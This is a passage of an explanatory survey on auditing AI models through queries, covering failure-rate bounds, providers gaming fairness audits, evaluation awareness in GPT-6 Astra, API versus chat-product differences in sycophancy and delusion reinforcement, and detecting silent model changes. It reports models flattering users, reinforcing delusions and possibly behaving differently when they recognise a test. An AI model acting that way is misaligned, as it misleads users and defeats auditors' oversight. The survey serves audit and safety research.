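Cen and Alur ask what an auditor could learn from four things: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the way its components connect, without the weights) and the finished model. They argue that the first three cannot show how the finished system behaves, because the same data, procedure or architecture can lead to models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Two companies could train on the same balanced collection of résumés, and one could end up with a biased model and the other with an unbiased one. Only tests of the finished models would reveal the difference, and black-box access is the weakest form of access that allows such tests. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting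 its components.

They also see practical advantages in using queries. Queries don't expose a company's code or data. An auditor can run them before release and use them to test situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works on systems with different internals, so an auditor doesn't have to redesign it whenever a developer changes the architecture.

Cen and Alur consider AI especially well suited to this kind of test. To audit a firm's human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring, give them a set of applications and hope they decided as they normally would. The recruiters could easily misreport their preferences. With an AI system, the auditor can test as many applications as they can pay for, and Cen and Alur write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

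That guarantee is too strong. It holds only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and the system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Cen and Alur list manipulation by developers among the problems they leave open.

### Where the two papers agree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context, since it can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who could query the ranking system might have noticed that such posts did well, but would have had to infer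 the reason. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but object to audits that rely on them alone.

Researchers still disagree about how much further access auditors should normally get. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever the public needs more scrutiny. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because audits that depend on the peculiarities of each system don't scale.

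The two papers also address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main case is New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. An auditor with a suitable sample of applicants can estimate those rates from outputs, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything more. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples are rare or hidden failures. Cen and Alur seem right that outputs can be enough to measure average differences between groups, and Casper and colleagues seem right that outputs are not enough to show that a model never does something.

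### What a thousand clean answers show

One harmful answer proves that a failure exists. A run of harmless answers can't prove that no failure exists, but it does limit how common failures can be. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, and an auditor draws n prompts independently and at random. The chance that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

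(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a thousand answers without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the model then answers a billion prompts, the test result is compatible with up to three million failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish between these cases.

The table shows how the bound shrinks with more queries. The costs are based on the roughly $0.0004 per short answer that Young and Matthews paid in their pain audit. The last column is based on a person spending 30 seconds checking each answer.

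| Clean answers | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion prompts | Cost of queries | Time to check answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million | $0.04 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | $0.40 | 8 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | $40 | 830 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | $1,190 | 25,000 hours |

Queries are cheap enough that Cen and Alur's point about repetition holds up well, but checking the answers is expensive. A program can count every "yes" and "no" in a hiring audit, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous. Auditors can give that job to another model, but this weakens the bound on the failure rate. If the second model detects only half of the failures, a thousand answers in which it detects none are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%.

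The bound also weakens for smaller groups of users. If only 50 of the thousand prompts are in African American English, the bound on the failure rate for that dialect is about 6%. Similar prompts weaken it too. An auditor who runs 50 cases under 20 names each gets a thousand answers, but they contain no more information than 50 if the model responds the same way to every version of a case.

What an audit can prove also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. If the auditor presumes that the system complies with the rules, the company gains by releasing as little data as possible, because a tiny audit will rarely find strong evidence of anything. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to supply the evidence.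 Suppose the limit is one failure in a thousand prompts. A model at that limit would produce a thousand clean answers 37% of the time, so the company would need about 3,000 clean answers to overturn the presumption.

New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify whether the audit should presume compliance or noncompliance. Cen and Alur point out that a significant result can overturn the presumption but never confirm it. If an audit presumes compliance, a perfectly fair hiring tool is therefore very unlikely to produce a significant result, however much data the employer provides.

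### When the test prompts differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor drew. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries to a black-box system cannot guarantee anything without further assumptions, and Cen and Alur say that an auditor needs a model of where the inputs come from. The bound describes real use only if the test prompts are a random sample of real prompts.

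Academics rarely have such a sample, so they write prompts themselves or take them from public collections. Suppose 2% of real prompts are in a language that the test left out. The model could fail on all of them without affecting the test result, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 2.3%, or 23 million failures in a billion prompts.

If the test includes every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the auditor can still bound the failure rate in real use. As long as no kind is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the rate on test prompts, so the bound becomes 3k/n. With k = 10, the bound is 3% after a thousand answers with no failures. But the auditor needs to know something about real use to choose k, and usually the company has that information.

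Random sampling also gives little evidence of how a model responds to people who are trying to make it misbehave. They will try different wordings until one works, and a prompt that almost never occurs in ordinary use can become common once it circulates online.

### Passing the audit without removing the bias

A company that knows what an auditor will ask can change the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators and researchers search for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then gave a much better impression of Meta's advertisements than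 a general check would have.

Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers a company would need to falsify in a fairness audit. They consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and an auditor who compares two groups' rates of "yes", as with the callback gap. The audit allows a gap of up to ε. If the real gap is d and the smaller group in the audit has n_min members, the company has to change at least

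(d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. The reason is that changing one answer moves a group's rate by one divided by the size of that group. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, each change moves the gap by half a percentage point, and two changes hide an excess of one point. Larger audits are harder to manipulate, but not by much in relative terms. To erase the gap of 2.12 points that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI would have had to change 510 of 48,048 answers, or about 1%. Nothing in that audit suggests that any company did so.

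An auditor can set traps by including queries for which they already know the system's normal answers, for instance from sending the same queries earlier as an ordinary customer. But if the company falsifies only two of 400 answers, 20 traps would catch it less than 10% of the time. Godinot and colleagues propose instead to hide the audit inside a much larger set of cases. The company must label them all, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique to read a chosen few labels without revealing which. They prove that a company must then falsify substantially more answers to pass, which makes it easier to catch. This requires a regulator with the power to impose the procedure. Academics lack that power, but they can send queries from an ordinary account, so the company may not know it is being audited.

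Hiding the queries doesn't protect an audit if the company changes the model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap between groups stays accurate for any new model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The paper shows with an example that a random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this test.

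Suppose an auditor measures the gap in acceptance rates between two groups in a known, fixed population. The company's model rejects everyone in the first group. The second group has 800 members, and the company can choose a model that produces any pattern of decisions among them. The auditor picks 400 of the 800 at random, finds that the model rejects all of them and correctly reports that the gap is zero. The company then switches to a model that still rejects those 400 but accepts the other 400. The gap is now 50 percentage points, even though every answer in the audit record still matches the model's decisions.

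Better-chosen queries can prevent this when the auditor knows the model is simple. For example, if a lender accepts everyone above some credit score, ten queries can locate that threshold among a thousand possible scores, and the threshold determines every other decision. Yan and Zhang found the best possible strategy of this kind for any finite family of models, but it takes too much computation to be practical. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends this idea with queries that each contain one person from every protected group. The auditor never sees the decision on any individual, which makes the model harder to copy.

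Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, cite an earlier proof that no black-box strategy does better than random sampling for sufficiently flexible models. Large language models are flexible enough for this to apply. The paper then calculates how much unfairness a company can add after an audit of at most B people. Let N be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap between groups if the company reversed them, and let s_max be the size of the larger group. The company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s_max. With two groups of 1,000 and half of each accepted, N is 1,000, so even an ideally chosen audit of 400 people leaves room for a gap of 60 percentage points.

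This worst case assumes the company can produce any pattern of decisions. When Verma and colleagues tried the same manipulation with actual logistic regression models and neural networks, they could add less unfairness than the formula allows. A company would also need a reason to discriminate so drastically. The results show what an audit can't rule out, but they don't measure how often companies cheat.

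A developer can also pass a familiar test without changing anything after the audit or intending to deceive anyone. Hiring audits often take their names from published lists. If a company trains its model to give the same answer for every name on those lists, the callback gap will disappear, but the model may still treat people differently by dialect or neighbourhood. Hofmann and colleagues' results on dialect fit this pattern.

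### Explanations from a remote service

Some laws give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but a single explanation from a remote service can't show that the service didn't discriminate. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves this, and compares the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin but gives them another reason.

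The proof makes assumptions that favour the user. The service must explain every yes-or-no decision, and the explanation must be true of the user's own data and consistent with the decision. The user sees only their own case, and the data include at least one feature the service may legitimately use, such as income, as well as some it may not, such as nationality.

The service makes its decision using nationality, then builds a second model that uses only legitimate features and gives this one person the same decision. It presents the second model as the explanation. For example, a lender might tell a foreign applicant who earns €30,000 that it rejects anyone who earns less than €35,000. The applicant can confirm the income and the rejection, but can't see that a citizen with the same income got the loan. Such a second model always exists, because it only has to match a single decision.

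People who compare their explanations may find a contradiction, but Le Merrer and Trédan found this unlikely in practical settings. A paired audit works better here because it compares decisions rather than stated reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan note that associations already test nightclubs this way.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test without any instruction from the company. Signs that a model has recognised a test, such as written reasoning about how a grader will mark its answer, are called evaluation awareness. According to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), who lists these highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without stating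 it. The news site Forkast reported that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length.

A clean test result is harder to interpret if the model recognises the test, although recognition does not necessarily change its behaviour. Suppose a model shows no failures on a thousand test prompts, but recognises 41% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 590 answers are then evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If it recognises every prompt, the test sets no limit on failures in ordinary use. The auditor usually can't tell which situation applies, particularly if the model doesn't reveal that it has recognised the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence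 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Apollo's figure comes from safety tests, and models may recognise a hiring prompt with a single résumé as a test more often or less often than that. Auditors can check whether recognition changes the results by running the same comparison in an obvious form and a disguised one, much as Lukk did with the appeals for money. They should do this even when they find a gap, because a model that recognises a bias test might overcorrect. Overcorrection could be one reason most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit slightly favoured Black-coded names. The audit's design can't distinguish an overcorrection that appears only in tests from a preference that would also affect real applicants.

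## Why API results may not describe the product people use

An audit through an API may describe a different system from the one most people use, even if the model answers a test as it would answer anyone else. The public mostly uses these models through chat products such as ChatGPT, where the company adds its own instructions, tools and filters. Researchers usually test through the API because it is faster and gives them more control. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In 96% of these studies, the researchers relied mainly on APIs.

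### What a chat product adds to the model

Between the user's question and the answer on the screen, a chat product may add several layers that an ordinary API query misses.

| Layer | In the chat product | In an ordinary API query |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden instructions from the company, for example on tone and safety | None, unless the researcher writes one |
| Routing | Software may choose which model answers, depending on the question or the account | The request names the model |
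| Search and other tools | The product may search the web automatically | Off, unless the researcher switches them on |
| Memory | The product may carry over details from earlier conversations | None |
| Personalisation | Answers may depend on the user's settings, subscription or linked records | Only what the researcher puts in the prompt |
| Output filters | Software may block or change an answer before the user sees it | Possibly different filters, which the researcher can't inspect |

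Researchers can imitate some of these layers, for instance by pasting in an invented conversation history, but they don't know exactly what the company's own versions contain.

Routing between models is harder to imitate through an API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that OpenAI announced ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. They found no indication that API queries to GPT-4o are rerouted this way. An API audit of how ChatGPT answers a suicidal user could therefore test a different model from the one that would respond in the product.

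### The same questions through both routes

The broadest comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), covers seven systems and nine benchmarks. The researchers sent identical prompts to two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini, each through both the API and the website. Six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers cut their 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three test factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy.

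Wang and colleagues ran five trials between March and May 2026. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds, so a model update between the two tests could not explain a difference. They used a fresh browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question. They also switched off memory, personal settings and tools, except for Gemini's web search, which could not be turned off, so they asked the model not to search.

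Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% through the interface.

The gap between API and interface scores varied a good deal by benchmark. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% through the interface. On a set of school science questions, the two scores were nearly equal.

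The table gives the results for bias and sycophancy. In the bias test, BBQ, the model reads a short scene and answers a question about the people in it, with "not enough information" as one of three possible answers. The sycophancy test uses personal disputes from a Reddit forum, each told once from each person's side. The last two columns give the share of disputes in which the model told both people they had done nothing wrong.

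| System | BBQ accuracy, API | BBQ accuracy, interface | Sided with both, API | Sided with both, interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 93.1% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0% | 91.0% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
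| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2% | 91.3% | 13.4% | 21.2% |

The two routes also ranked the systems differently. The rank correlation between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Small random differences can reorder systems with such close scores, so the low average probably exaggerates how much the interface changes the rankings.

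On BBQ, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the ChatGPT website (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone who used the API scores to pick the less biased version of ChatGPT would have picked the one that did worse on the website.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. The test had 200 questions, so the API lead of 1.3 points amounts to fewer than three of them. When Wang and colleagues repeated BBQ from three ChatGPT accounts, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, and the lowest of these is almost the same as GPT 5.4 Thinking's score. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction for GPT 5.3 Instant, though it fell just short of statistical significance. On 198 BBQ questions, the model got 79.1% right through the interface without a login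 and 81.9% through the API. The two studies used different samples of questions and types of account, which may explain the disagreement, but it is still unclear whether GPT 5.3 Instant or GPT 5.4 Thinking is less biased in ChatGPT.

BBQ accuracy also doesn't measure a callback gap. A paired audit would find the same gap through the API and the chat product if the product's extra layers changed the answers for Black-coded and White-coded names equally. None of these comparisons includes a paired hiring audit, so they don't show whether the gap would be the same.

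### Why the gap is hard to explain

Hidden system prompts may explain much of the difference in consistency between API and interface results. For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues placed publicly circulating versions of the companies' prompts before the same API queries. Consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%.

Adding the prompts did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues put it at 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them, counting differences in either direction. Averaging the gaps they list for individual benchmarks gives lower figures, 3.8 points without and 4.2 with, but the conclusion is the same.

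Adding the published prompts to API calls changed the scores a lot, but often moved them away from the interface scores or past them. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% through the API and 91.3% through the interface, but the published prompt lowered its API score to 63.0%. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus sided with both people 20.8% of the time through the API and more often through the interface, but the prompt lowered its API rate to 12.0%. The prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash Fast's API rate from 14.2% to 44.1%, well past the interface's 33.2%.

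The circulating prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and instructions written for a product with tools and memory may work differently without them. Among the other settings, changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight.

The API and the chat interface may also serve different snapshots of a model. Companies generally don't reveal which snapshot the chat interface uses, so Wang and colleagues matched each product with the API model that seemed closest, based on its name and documentation. If a website runs a newer version, or one that is cheaper to operate, part of the gap in results comes from the model and not from the layers around it. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to recommend a repair, even though the user sees the same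 bad answer either way.

Web search also affects the API and the ChatGPT interface differently. Encarnación and colleagues found that switching on search lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, from 85.9% to 84.4% in the interface and from 88.5% to 80.6% through the API. The API scored higher than the interface only when search was off. Turning on the API's search tool evidently doesn't reproduce what ChatGPT does when it searches.

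A company can also change either the API or the web product without changing the other. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later the API still gave 75, but on the web 13 of 15 answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. An auditor who monitored only the API would have seen no change. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web tests but gave it a score of 25 every time through the API.

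### Flattery and delusion

Chat products are usually but not always more sycophantic than APIs, so auditors can't simply adjust their API results upwards. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, six of the seven systems sided with both people in a dispute more often in the interface. Klem and Peters used the same kind of test, along with three other measures of flattery, on 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They found that the interfaces were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek told both people that they were in the right in 43% of disputes through the interface and 82.3% through the API. Hostility may differ too. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires were less hostile through the API than through the interface.

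After news reports of chatbots encouraging people's delusions, Kirgis and colleagues tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to a user who is losing touch with reality or drifting into conspiracy theories. They wrote 14 opening messages, including one from a person who had slept two hours and believed that the lifts in their building were responding to them. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, with instructions to trust the chatbot and follow its lead. They ran each opening message on both models through two routes, for a total of 56 conversations.

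In the chat condition, research assistants copied messages by hand between Kimi K2 and the ChatGPT website. Two people graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, scoring each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
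| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

An API audit of GPT-4o would have made the product look considerably worse than it was. It would also have exaggerated OpenAI's progress, because the harmful score fell by a factor of 6.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5 when measured through the API, but by a factor of only 3.3 in the chat interface.

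The difference for GPT-4o is too large to dismiss as chance, since the standard errors on its two harmful scores are about 1.5 and 1.3. GPT-5's harmful scores are practically the same in both conditions, and its higher helpful score through the API could be due to chance, since there were 14 conversations in each condition.

GPT-4o's responses through the API and the chat product differed most at the start of a conversation, and by about the fifteenth turn both reinforced delusions to a similar degree. A system prompt whose influence fades as the conversation grows could explain this, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test that.

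The two graders often disagreed about individual replies (their scores correlated at 0.41), but the main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used, including GPT-5 as a third. A bigger limitation is that the user was simulated and instructed to be gullible, so the study can't measure how often real people have such conversations. Researchers would need records of real conversations to measure that, and the companies hold those records.

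### Health answers

A difference between ChatGPT and the API could also hurt someone seeking advice about symptoms. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and put each one to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API.

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's averaged 268. ChatGPT's answers also included a request for further details more often (76% compared with 54%), which can matter because a patient's first message may leave out something important. With GPT-5.4, these requests were instead more common in the API's answers (77% compared with 52%). An auditor who used the GPT-5.3 difference in requests to correct API results for GPT-5.4 would therefore have made them less accurate.

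The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to the patient's question. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of items they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-5.3, this overlap averaged 65% for two answers from the same route and 62% for two from different routes. They found no significant difference between routes in the levels of care the answers mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department. But they did not judge whether the advice was right, and even if the average difference is small, an individual answer could still miss an emergency.

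Encarnación and colleagues report that ChatGPT and the API had only 4% of their cited web pages in common. For GPT-5.4, Pu and colleagues found an overlap of about 11% between the two routes, but two answers from the same route shared only 17% or 18%. Much of the difference in sources is therefore ordinary variation from one answer to the next.

Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, which has no API equivalent. OpenAI built it for personal health questions, and it can draw on a user's medical records. It activated for 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight were about someone else's health. Its answers were much like those of ordinary ChatGPT, but the researchers had not connected any medical records.

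A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and did not recommend immediate care when the user had a blood clot in the lungs. If that is true, the fault may have depended on personal information that a test run in a fresh session would not include.

### Dialect in a shopping chatbot

Companies also build models into single-purpose products, which can fail in ways the model alone could not. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, works equally well for people who write in different dialects of English. Amazon offers Rufus through its website and app and does not disclose the system prompt, so the researchers typed the questions into the app by hand.

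The researchers began with questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They used a program based on linguists' descriptions of these dialects to rewrite the questions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made more versions without capital letters, without punctuation and with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

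One grammatical feature caused many of the errors. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus responded to 25 of 36 such questions (69%) by searching for other products. When the same questions included the verb, it gave a wrong response to 6 of 108 (6%). The prompts are variations on a handful of questions, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference is very large. An audit of the model alone would have missed this mistake, because a model without access to Amazon's catalogue could not have made it.

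Harvey and colleagues also tried auditing a copy of Rufus. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's and sent it 1,620 prompts through the API. The copy agreed with Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty. This is weaker evidence for auditing copies than it seems, because two chatbots that seldom express uncertainty will agree on most questions anyway. The copy also had no product information, so the researchers couldn't use it to check for wrong answers, which were the more serious problem.

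The paper also raises a doubt about the dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, which used tweets in African American English that paid workers had "translated" into standard English. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation, so the models may have been reacting partly to swearing or informality. Using software to rewrite the text avoids this problem, but real speakers may not write to a chatbot the way the software does.

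### Testing the product itself

Auditors can avoid the mismatch by testing the chat interface directly, but this is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours so as not to burden the companies' systems or trigger their defences against bots. At that rate, the 48,048 requests that Gao and colleagues sent to each model in their hiring audit would take 40 days per model.

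The method is also fragile. One website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so Wang and colleagues had to enter the text differently. Some sessions ended when a site blocked the automated browser. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated browsing, even for research. An auditor who uses the interface also can't control the temperature or see log probabilities.

Even then, the test may differ from ordinary use. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and personal settings to make their comparison fair, and Pu and colleagues used sessions with no history. Both therefore removed layers that could make one user's answers differ from another's. Pu and colleagues, like Kirgis and colleagues, would like an API that reproduces the chat product. This would solve the speed problem and might let researchers test those layers too.

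Whether an audit should use the API or the chat interface depends on the use being studied. An employer's screening software would probably reach a model through an API, with a system prompt from the software's vendor, so an API audit is closer to that use than a test of the ChatGPT website. Testing the chat interface is more relevant to people who ask ChatGPT about chest pain or recruiters who paste résumés into it.

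When the interface matters but running a full audit through it would take too long, auditors can run the main test through the API and repeat part of it in the product, by hand or with an automated browser. Harvey and colleagues recommend a similar check for anyone who audits a copy. In a hiring audit, checking 1,000 pairs of candidates would take 40 hours at Wang and colleagues' pace. If the model treated the two candidates in a pair differently as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did for Gao and colleagues, the check would measure the callback gap to within about 1.5 percentage points. It could then detect a large difference between the API and the product, but not one of half a point.

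## Whether an endpoint still serves the same model

An audit describes the model that answered the auditor's queries, but readers usually assume it also describes any model later served under the same name. That assumption fails if a company changes the model without announcing it, or if a reseller advertises one model and serves another. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the audit.

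### Changes behind an unchanged name

Companies sell many models as dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a snapshot's outputs. A name without a date, such as gpt-4o, can point to a newer snapshot from one day to the next.

Over 18 months, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeatedly asked GPT models to estimate an electrical property of a material from its chemical formula. GPT-4's error differed from its own average by up to 9%, and GPT-4o's by up to 43%. The researchers trace the jump in GPT-4o's error to a change in the endpoint on 20 November 2024. The smaller shifts may partly be random variation, since the models' answers also differed between runs on the same day.

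Some changes to an endpoint are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A model update during an audit can look like bias. Suppose an auditor sends all the White-coded candidates on Monday and all the Black-coded ones on Tuesday, and an overnight update lowers the model's rate of "yes" answers by 2 percentage points for everyone. The audit will find a callback gap of 2 points, about as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's, even though the model treats both groups alike. Auditors can prevent this by sending the two candidates in each pair seconds apart and in random order. But a reader who wants to know whether last year's gap still exists needs a way to tell whether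 the model has changed since.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one new answer doesn't prove that anything has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore test whether the endpoint's answers to the prompts the auditor cares about have the same distribution as answers from a reference. The reference for an open-weight model can be a copy of the published weights that the auditor runs, but for a closed model it can only be the same endpoint at an earlier date.

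The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources, then compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. If the two distributions are the same (P = Q), two answers from different sources should match about as well as two from the same source. If they match noticeably less, the distributions probably differ. In simulations, the test detected changes such as watermarking and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run) at a median rate of 77.4%.

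In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Someone who audits "Llama-3 8B" through a well-known company may therefore be auditing a modified version.

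### Tracking log probabilities

Model Equality Testing costs under a dollar per test, but running it every hour for a year is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper method for endpoints that return log probabilities:

1. Send the endpoint a single letter, "x", and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates for that token.
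2. Repeat the request, for example ten times in each of the two periods to be compared. Log probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, because the server processes each request alongside other customers' requests and on different chips.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value in that reply, since the missing value can't be higher.
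4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Pool all the replies, deal them at random into two equal groups and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was for the real periods.

With n tokens, and with ā₁(i) and ā₂(i) as the averages for token i in the two periods, the statistic is

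S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁(i) − ā₂(i)|

Suppose the replies contain only two tokens. In June their average log probabilities are −0.10 and −2.50, and in July they are −0.14 and −2.40. The first token's probability has fallen from about 90% to 87%, and the second's has risen from about 8% to 9%. The absolute differences between the log probabilities are 0.04 and 0.10, so S = 0.07.

Whether 0.07 is a lot depends on how much this endpoint normally fluctuates, so the shuffling is necessary. If 300 of 1,000 shuffles produce an S of 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.3 and the difference could easily be chance. If only two do, the p-value is 0.002 and chance is a poor explanation.

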